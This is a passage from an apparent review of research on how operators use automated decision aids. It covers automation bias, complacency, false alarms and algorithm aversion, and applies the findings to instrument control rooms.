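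Knowing whether the person or the system is more accurate overall doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to overturn. Participants' confidence before the test also had no reliable relation to their accuracy. Three people who had made no errors alone made one, two and three errors with the system. A small number of others scored 100% with its help. Their scores show that a person can catch the system's errors without adding new ones, but with only 40 pairs, some of those perfect scores could be luck.

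In both tasks, the participant looked at one picture and gave one answer, but an instrument operator often has to probe the equipment and watch how it responds. Patton and colleagues tested a task closer to this with 126 online participants. Each participant steered a ship to find out which of six other ships was responding to its movements by hunting or shadowing it. They could make up to 35 moves before answering, and from the sixth move an aid highlighted the most likely ship. The accuracy of participants with the aid again fell between that of people alone and that of the aid alone.

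| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Coloured dots | 84% | 93% | 90% |
| Faces, earlier experiments | 76% | 98% | 85% |
| Faces, 2024 experiment | 82% | 95% | 91% |
| Hostile ships | about 50% | 87% | 75% |

Only the bird task produced synergy, and it is also the only one in which the person was the better judge.

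*Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion* reports an experiment in which two people who judged together whether a scene had changed were more sensitive than the better of the two alone. Pairs of people can evidently combine their judgements in a way that these participants could not combine theirs with the aid's. However, two volunteers are probably closer in ability than a student and a 93% accurate aid, so they have more to gain from combining. They can also explain to each other what they saw.

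### Radiologists and the weight of a second reading

The participants in the experiments described so far had no training in the task. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists received an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both with each case. Researchers who later reused the data counted 140 radiologists. The AI's predictions were probabilities, so the radiologists saw a graded reading, like the participants in the dots experiment who saw a number beside the verdict.

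The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the predictions' lack of benefit to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as statistically independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same image.

The second error, treating the two readings as independent, leads people to count the shared evidence twice. When the readings agree, this makes people too certain. When the readings disagree and the AI is the better reader, it makes people trust the AI too little. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, an operator who wrongly assumed independence would give their own reading nearly twice the relative weight it deserves. Giving the AI too little weight also shifts the decision toward the operator's own reading.

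A more recent experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people underweight an AI's advice, this time given as recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, most cases are best assigned to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The experiment doesn't show how hard the errors are to correct.

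The result on contextual information is more encouraging for instrument crews, who may also have information that the software lacks, like the opened valve in the earlier example.

### How far this reaches a trained operator and a rare fault

In these experiments, half of the face pairs matched, each dot picture belonged to one of two colours, and every ship trial contained exactly one hostile ship. Instrument faults can be much rarer. If a fault occurs in one monitoring period out of 200, accuracy is a poor measure, because an operator who never reports a fault is right 99.5% of the time. The machine in the earlier example of rare faults is far more useful but is right only 95% of the time. To test for synergy in that setting, an experimenter would have to count misses and false alarms separately and decide how serious each is.

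The rarity of faults also affects whether an operator should follow the machine's advice. The dot and face aids were right in at least 93% of their verdicts, whichever answer they gave, so participants who overruled them were usually wrong. In the rare-fault example, only 9% of alarms are true, so an operator may be right to overrule most of them. The evidence that people give good advice too little weight therefore applies best to jobs where the machine's verdicts are mostly right, such as a shifter's review of histograms during a bad week, when many of them really are faulty.

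Operators also have a harder time learning how reliable their software is. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got feedback after every picture. An operator in the rare-fault example would wait about 2,000 periods to see ten real faults, and might never find out whether some of the alarms were true. The participants underweighted the aid despite having unusually good information about it, so there is little reason to expect operators, who have less information, to weight their software correctly.

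Training makes a difference, though how much is unclear. In the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Radiologists are the best comparison for instrument operators, because they train for years and look for conditions that most of their patients don't have. In Agarwal's experiment, they gained nothing from the AI on average. Experience does not reliably protect against bad advice either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%.

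Some instrument work falls outside these comparisons. The 2024 meta-analysis includes only tasks that the person and the machine can each perform alone. Nobody can watch the 230,000 control-system variables of the Advanced Light Source unaided, so it is more useful to ask there whether a person adds anything to the software. The experiments also required participants to examine every case. On a real shift, an operator may look only at what the software flags, and then nobody checks for the faults it misses.

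## When do operators follow wrong advice or miss what the machine missed?

When a machine is right 93% of the time, a team's average accuracy does not show what people do in the other 7% of cases. Experimenters usually study those cases by creating the failures themselves, suppressing an alarm that should have sounded or supplying a diagnosis that the available readings contradict. They have mostly tested students, pilots, clinicians and paid online workers, not instrument crews, but one of the simulated tasks, supervising a space capsule's life-support system, is close to what an instrument operator does.

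### Gauges that nobody watched

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they steered, watched gauges and responded to events. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and announced events that needed a response. The gauges were always correct, but the computer was occasionally wrong. When it failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took the action 65% of the time.

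The events were evidently easy to spot for anyone looking. Students without the computer had to look because nothing else would have told them about a problem, while those with the computer could wait for it to alert them. The 65% is harder to interpret because students without the computer never received a wrong recommendation, so they provide no comparison.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already found a similar lapse in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*. In their study, 24 non-pilots steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Occasionally the automation failed to correct an engine fault, and the participant had to notice and step in. Participants whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout caught 33% of these failures, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught 82%. When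 participants had only the engine gauges to watch, they detected failures very well under either pattern.

People seem to become this inattentive only when the machine behaves consistently and they have other work to do. Many instrument operators work under both conditions. An operator at an X-ray laser, for example, may have to control hundreds of settings as well as watch a monitor that has behaved the same way all week.

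A busy person has good reason to check a reliable system only occasionally, so missing a failure is not by itself evidence of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki therefore argued in 2000 that researchers must compare how often a person checks with how often an ideal operator would. Few experiments can do this, because it is hard to tell what a participant looked at and harder to define what they should have looked at.

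### Supervising a space capsule

AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a control-room job, partly solves both problems. In the version that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used for *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an automatic system keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of a remote space capsule within limits. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including blocked and leaking valves and a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to find the cause and send the right repair order, then control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. If the order is wrong, the warning light stays red. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

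A decision aid can offer a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. To check it, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, and the reading appears for ten seconds. The simulation records every click, and the experimenters worked out in advance which checks would confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults take two readings, and others take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changes something and watches how the system responds. The experimenters measure how well participants verified the advice by the share of the necessary checks they made before sending the repair order.

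Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) introduced this measure in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, an experiment with 24 participants. The aid gave correct diagnoses until late in the experiment, when it gave a wrong one that 21% of participants followed. These participants had generally been accepting the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than the others, but still incompletely. In another AutoCAMS experiment that year, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

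Manzey and colleagues then ran two larger experiments. The 56 engineering students in the first spent four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on its faults. One group of 14 worked without an aid. The other three groups each had a different aid. One gave a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the repair itself once the participant approved. The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th incorrectly.

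Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The participants therefore knew enough to find the fault, but many missed it because the aid gave a different answer.

| AutoCAMS experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008 | 21% |
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008 | 75% |
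| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier failure | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, one earlier failure | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The rates vary too much across near-identical simulations for any of them to serve as an estimate for a control room. But they show that the error is common among trained people who have the correct information one click away.

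The aid still improved accuracy overall. In the first experiment, participants diagnosed almost every fault correctly when the aid was right, while the group without an aid averaged 91% over the same period. Across all 19 faults, including the one the aid got wrong, the aided participants were right about 98% of the time. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid could have misdiagnosed one fault in five before they lost their advantage. But this calculation treats all faults as equally serious. An aid that fails mainly on a rare fault that destroys a component could be more accurate than the crew and still cost the facility more money than working without it.

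### Looking without seeing

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained such errors mainly by attention. An operator with several tasks has limited attention and directs it where it seems most needed. Each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust in the aid, so the operator puts a little less effort into checking the next one. As long as the aid is right, checking less has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to check even less. Some researchers call this "learned carelessness". When the aid fails, the operator trusts it less and checks it more.

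On this account, the typical operator who follows wrong advice never takes in the evidence against it. Another explanation is that operators see the contrary evidence but give more weight to the machine's advice, which is a bias in judgement. The AutoCAMS records allow a partial test. If inattention always meant leaving readings unopened, everyone who followed the wrong diagnosis should have skipped some necessary checks. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 7 of the 18 operators who followed it had done so. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the aid unequivocally.

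Judging by the timing of their clicks, participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the participants who missed it were still looking at the readings but no longer processing what they saw. This is plausible, but people who notice a contradiction naturally stop to examine it, so the extra time could be as much a result of noticing the error as a cause.

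In the second experiment, the simulation therefore stopped as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The experimenters then asked them which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the 88 participants, 11 had accepted the diagnosis, and six of these had not made all the necessary checks. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but had followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

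By contrast, only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings. That difference is striking, but the questions came after the decision, and people remember a surprise better than a routine reading. The three who misreported the nitrogen flow may have seen the true value and then inferred a different one from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Eye tracking also supports the attention account. In a 2007 flight simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which Manzey and colleagues cite, some pilots looked directly at the indicator showing which mode their flight management system was in and still made an error about the mode.

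Few of the errors in AutoCAMS therefore seem to come from operators actively discounting contrary evidence, although five people are too few to establish how many do. This poses a practical difficulty for a facility, because a computer log can record that a shifter opened every histogram but not whether the shifter took any of them in.

### What one failure teaches

The second experiment also tested how experience with the aid changes behaviour. All 88 participants used the most automated aid, which carried out the repair after approval. Half saw it give five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and half saw twenty. In each half, some had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

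Only two of the 44 participants who had seen the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, those with an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks and the others made 92.0%. The reduction in errors is statistically significant but rests on only eleven errors. These findings agree with the earlier result from Bahner, Hüper and Manzey that seeing failures in training leads people to check more.

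After an early failure, participants' ratings of their trust in the aid dropped sharply and took most of the session to recover. Their checking stayed near-perfect even as the ratings rose. An operator who says they trust the software again may still be checking it carefully, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

The number of correct diagnoses mattered much less than the attention account would suggest. Among participants who had seen no earlier failure, six accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and only three did so after twenty, whereas the account predicts more errors after twenty. The difference could easily be chance, but it does not suggest that carelessness grows with every success. The share of necessary checks did not fall significantly over the session either. Participants in the first experiment did stop opening readings that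 were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort because it did not harm the participants' diagnoses.

A laboratory session may be too short for a decline in checking to appear. The longest in this experiment lasted about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that real operators develop their habits over months and years. For the same reason, the experiment can't establish whether seeing a failure would still make operators check months later.

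### The effort of checking and correcting

Participants checked less when checking was harder. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for medium ones and 91.1% for the hardest. The decline was steepest among those whose aid carried out the repair. They usually opened the readings for the hardest faults but often left out the two interventions needed to tell the faults apart.

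The same group also accepted diagnoses faster, sending a repair order after 21 seconds on average. The groups with the less automated aids took about 28 seconds, even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Approving a diagnosis finished most of the first group's work at once, so they had more to gain from doing it quickly. They were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis (5 of 14, compared with 6 and 7 in the other two groups), but with groups this small, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

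Other experiments did find that wrong advice does more harm when it includes an action. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tailplane. Some had an aid that identified where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response, which pilots followed even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it was mistaken. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated military command decisions.

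Lorenz and colleagues (2002) got a contrasting result in an earlier study with a version of the capsule task. They compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. Participants with the second aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses, possibly because they could not finish sooner by agreeing and so used the waiting time to check. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups also differed in time pressure and that practice had strong effects. Still, what the operator gains by agreeing quickly may matter as much as how much of the task is automated.

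People can also let more wrong advice through when rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which online workers reviewed annotations that an AI system had already filled in. Some had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected an annotation, and this requirement led them to make fewer corrections and miss more errors. With 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is by far the largest of the experiments here.

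Reviewing annotations is more like a shifter's work than repairing a space capsule is. If a shifter can accept the software's "good" label with one click but has to identify the failed component and write a log entry to reject it, the experiment suggests that they would reject fewer wrong labels than if rejecting also took one click, even with the same evidence on the screen. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be for someone who has to work with the spoiled data afterwards.

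Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI and automation were also better at catching errors. About half of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced those answers. However, the experimenters did not assign people to be sceptical, so sceptics may have differed from the others in other ways, such as age. Workers aged 35 and over overlooked fewer errors than younger ones.

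The share of wrong annotations on the first few screens had no measurable relation to how well annotators did later, but in AutoCAMS one early failure made participants check more for the rest of the session. Feedback may explain the difference. An AutoCAMS participant who sends the wrong repair order sees the warning light stay red, whereas an annotator who overlooks an early error may never discover it. If so, people learn to check more after a failure only if they notice it, and crews would learn much more from a false quench that shuts down a cavity than from a bad histogram that the software passed.

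### Workload and time pressure

The 1993 experiment is the classic evidence that people rely more on a machine when they are busy, but later results are less consistent. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on warnings that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected these mistakes. When the software flagged a real error, participants made far fewer prescribing errors.

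Perhaps interruptions in a prescribing task compete for attention less constantly than steering does. After an interruption, the prescription is still there to check. Someone who is steering has to keep looking away from the gauges, and an engine fault may come and go in the meantime. If this is right, workload should matter more for operators who have to watch something live than for those who review recorded data.

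Unlike extra tasks, time pressure strains operators by limiting the time for each decision. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested it with 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an estimate from a working AI system beside each one. About half of the system's estimates were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

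When the experts worked with the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. They counted an error as automation bias when an expert who had been on the correct side alone moved to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate on that side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. Although the AI brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, it moved experts to the wrong side of 25% somewhat more often than to the correct side.

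Some of those changes would probably have happened without the AI, because estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal. An expert who judged 27% in the first round might well judge 23% in the second. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it could not measure how often this happens. The 7% could therefore overstate the AI's effect.

There were 19 of these errors both with and without the countdown. They were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but with only 19 errors in each group and a spread of about 20 points in both, the difference could easily be chance.

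Their evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger. They measured reliance by how far each final estimate had moved from the expert's first estimate $I$ towards the AI's estimate $A$. If $F$ is the final estimate, then

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

Reliance is 0 if the expert kept the original estimate and 1 if the expert adopted the AI's. An expert who first judged 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small increase.

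Rosbach and colleagues describe the pull towards the AI's estimate as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. A weight of about one half is about right for two equally accurate observers who err independently, so the weight alone doesn't show a bias. But the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less than when it was good, which does suggest one. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to ignore the bad advice.

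Rosbach and colleagues also cite other experiments, some in which people relied more on automation when time was short and some in which they relied less. For an instrument operator, the effect may depend on whether accepting the advice is quicker than ignoring it.

### Are experts safer?

Much of this evidence comes from students and online workers, so the errors might partly reflect who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) make this argument in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which compares experiments on AI systems that help people analyse data. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their work. Three tested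 experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of task.

Five, two and three make ten studies, not nine. The pattern is still clear enough, but its cause is unclear because the experts in these studies knew more than the online workers, cared more about the answers and did different tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche favour motive as the explanation. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and people who gain nothing from a careful answer tend to settle for one that is good enough. They add that most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may encourage people to rely on the machine.

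Lack of motivation cannot be the whole explanation. Manzey's students checked more than 90% of what they needed to check, and most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis in his first experiment had opened every necessary reading. By that measure, at least, they were trying. In the annotation experiment, paying people for performance did not improve their results, and *Bias in the Loop* suggests that the workers were already making a considerable effort. But a small payment is a weak substitute for a pathologist's concern for a patient or a visiting team's concern for its last sample.

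There is some evidence that skill helps people resist wrong advice. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, and experts who had been more confident in their own first estimates also relied on it slightly less. But this measure doesn't distinguish following good advice from following bad advice, so an experienced pathologist who moves less towards every AI estimate avoids some errors but also loses some corrections. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is more informative because it shows that wrong AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists considerably less than that of the least experienced. Even so, when the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not, although they were doing their usual job.

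That result also contradicts the idea that experts are safe when the task is their own. The findings may disagree partly because researchers express the error in different ways. Rosbach's 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Manzey's 43% is the share of people (18 of 42) who accepted one planted error. Counted in Rosbach's way, those 18 mistakes would be about 2% of 798 diagnoses (42 people with 19 faults each), which would make the students look more resistant to bad advice than the pathologists.

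A facility can use the share of all decisions in which people accept a machine's error to estimate how much damage to expect overall, and this share will be low for any aid that seldom fails. The share of the machine's errors that people accept measures how much protection the operator provides, which is what someone deciding whether to keep a person in the loop needs to know. A study that reports only the overall share can find little bias simply because the machine made few mistakes. With a small group of experts, it may also record too few of those mistakes to detect a real bias.

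A fair test would give experts and novices the same planted errors, vary how much each person had at stake, and report how many of the errors each group accepted. No one has yet run such a test, but experience seems likely to protect operators somewhat, especially when the software is wrong about something they know well. Experience should therefore help a staff scientist reject a wrong diagnosis of a failing motor more than a wrong judgement that an unfamiliar sample has yielded enough data.

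## When do operators reject advice that is right?

Operators often reject correct advice because much of the machine's earlier advice was wrong. Others reject it even when the machine has no record of frequent errors, and some who appear to be rejecting good advice are making the best decision available. The experiments on this question tested students, paid volunteers and military cadets. No one appears to have repeated them with instrument operators, and the closest field evidence comes from air traffic control.

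### Crying wolf

Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the classic account of how each false alarm makes the next warning less believable. After enough false alarms, people may stop responding altogether. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, so a better detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

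Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so they ignored about three quarters of the alarms when only a quarter were true. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

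Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually worse than following a fixed rule. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and the operator cannot tell which. An operator who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. One who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), because they ignore some true alarms and answer some false ones.

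The loss can be much larger when the two mistakes have different costs. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are true, $q$ the share the operator responds to, $C_M$ the cost of ignoring a true alarm and $C_F$ the cost of responding to a false one. If the operator chooses at random which alarms to answer, the average cost per alarm is

$$q(1-p)\,C_F + (1-q)\,p\,C_M$$

The expected loss changes linearly with $q$, the share of alarms answered, so the best policy is always to answer every alarm or none. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, a needless response counts as a loss of 1, and ignoring a true alarm counts as a loss of 10. Over 100 alarms, the expected loss is 75 for answering all of them, 250 for answering none, and about 206 for answering a random quarter to match the share that are true.

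*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments with money at stake in which participants kept matching even though the outcomes contained no pattern they could exploit. Many matchers rated the fixed rule as better after hearing it described. Matchers also scored lower than people who used the fixed rule on a test of questions whose obvious first answer is wrong. Matching therefore seems to be a first impulse that people can correct but often don't.

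However, a response rate that matches the share of true alarms does not prove that an operator is making this mistake. If 25% of alarms are true, an operator who could always tell true alarms from false ones would also answer exactly 25% of them. Answering a few alarms from a detector that is usually wrong can also be useful, because a crew that ignores all of them might never discover that the detector has improved.

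### What false alarms do to silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies how people use warnings, argued in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses should affect different behaviour. An operator's readiness to act on an alarm (compliance) should depend on how often alarms are correct, and readiness to assume all is well without one (reliance) should depend on how often silence is correct. If a detector raises many false alarms but never misses a fault, its operator has good reason to double-check the alarms but no reason to keep watching while it is silent.

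In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report with a 2007 journal version, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and students had to work out whether its value had left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. Eight students had no aid and eight had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of the 80 trials, and the experimenters told these students which kind of error to expect. One aid caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

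| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ($d'$) in detecting faults | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a fault after a true alarm | 0.91* | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

*Time taken on the corresponding trials, without an alarm.

Misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed faults kept checking the gauge when the aid was silent, and caught 95% of the faults it missed. When it sounded an alarm, they responded as fast as students with the perfect aid, which was sensible because its alarms were always true.

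False alarms slowed students so much that they reported faults later than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were mostly double-checking them. They also accepted 35% of the false ones. Contrary to Meyer's prediction, they steered worse even before any alarm sounded, apparently because they were looking at the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance and are more harmful overall than misses. They suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss late or never, so false alarms may convince them that the whole system is bad.

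The evidence about reliance is weaker than it looks, because the aid with false alarms went off in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. A student who glanced at the gauge in the short silence before an alarm could have been preparing for it, since it was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that students who had prepared should have responded faster, not slower. Operators have much less reason to prepare on an instrument that stays silent for hours, so false alarms may reduce reliance less there.

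Results from other experiments differ on whether false alerts or misses are worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered in a flight task while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but steered better. An alert that gave four false alerts for every miss produced better results than one more prone to misses. The results may differ because of how many false alarms people faced and how hard each one was to check, since Dixon's students had to do mental arithmetic every time.

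### How reliable must an aid be?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

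In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a better method. They measured how large each benefit or harm was, and left out studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a threshold of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

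The two estimates share most of their studies, so they are only weak confirmation of each other, and very few of those studies found any harm. In the later analysis, every harmful result came from two studies by one research group using similar tasks, one of which was the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Rein and colleagues point out that they could not have calculated a threshold without those two studies. A single percentage is also a poor guide, because two aids in the gauge experiment had quite different effects even though both were 60% reliable.

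The percentage also depends on whether one counts the cases where software correctly raises no alarm. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, when two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and below the interval when they didn't. On an accelerator, counting such cases would likewise make software look reliable even if most of its alarms were false, as in the earlier histogram example, so a facility shouldn't use 70% as an acceptance test.

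A more basic reason to doubt a universal threshold is that an aid with 70% accuracy could help someone who is right 55% of the time on their own but distract someone who is right 90% of the time. Neither analysis took into account how accurate people were without the aid in each study.

### Aversion and appreciation

People also reject good advice from machines that have never bothered them with alarms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave this behaviour its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. They chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which in some experiments were their own. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they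 had seen it outperform the person. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked participants to estimate quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then let them revise their estimates after seeing a numerical suggestion. Participants moved further towards the suggestion when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The effect was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts for their work relied on the algorithm less than other participants did, which reduced their accuracy.

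The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may begin with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. Their response to a failure also depends on whether they can check the advice. In the simulated space capsule, one early failure made participants check the aid more carefully for the rest of the session. Dietvorst's participants could not check a forecast in advance, so they could act on their distrust only by choosing someone else's forecast.

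Logg's finding about professionals is the more worrying one for an instrument crew. Operators see their software fail, often have to choose between its answer and their own, and know the work well. All three conditions made rejection more likely in these experiments, although neither set of forecasting tasks resembles running an instrument.

### Good aids underused, poor aids overused

In many control-room tasks, operators can see the evidence themselves and compare it with the machine's answer. McCarley (2020) tested such a task with an aid that had a sensitivity of 3 and displayed a confidence level for each answer. People with the aid did little better than the least efficient strategies he considered, and they combined their judgement with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

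A common explanation is that operators follow a machine when they trust it more than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 80 students who acted as quality inspectors. The students judged whether each product was faulty from the length of vertical bars in a picture, and half of the products were faulty. Each student first worked alone, then judged 200 products with an aid that recommended "sort out" or "pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. All of the students received feedback during training, but only half were still told after each later decision whether it was right.

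The table compares the students' sensitivity with the aid's. The last row applies Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for an ideal operator and assumes that the student's and the aid's errors were independent.

| Sensitivity ($d'$) | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone, average of all 80 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Together, no further feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Together, with feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |
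| Ideal combination | about 2.9 | about 1.9 |

Without feedback, students gained no statistically significant benefit from an aid that was much more accurate than they were. With feedback, they followed it more and came close to its accuracy. A poor aid made students less accurate than they had been alone, and feedback did not help. An ideal student would have gained slightly even from the poor aid, so the harm came from giving it too much weight.

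Students rated their trust in the good aid after training at 3.35 out of 5 and their confidence in their own unaided decisions at 3.48. They therefore trusted the aid about as much as themselves, although its judgments were much better than theirs. They rated the poor aid at only 2.53 but still partly followed it, which they would not have done if they were simply choosing whichever they trusted more. Their confidence in their own decisions had no measurable relation to how much they used either aid.

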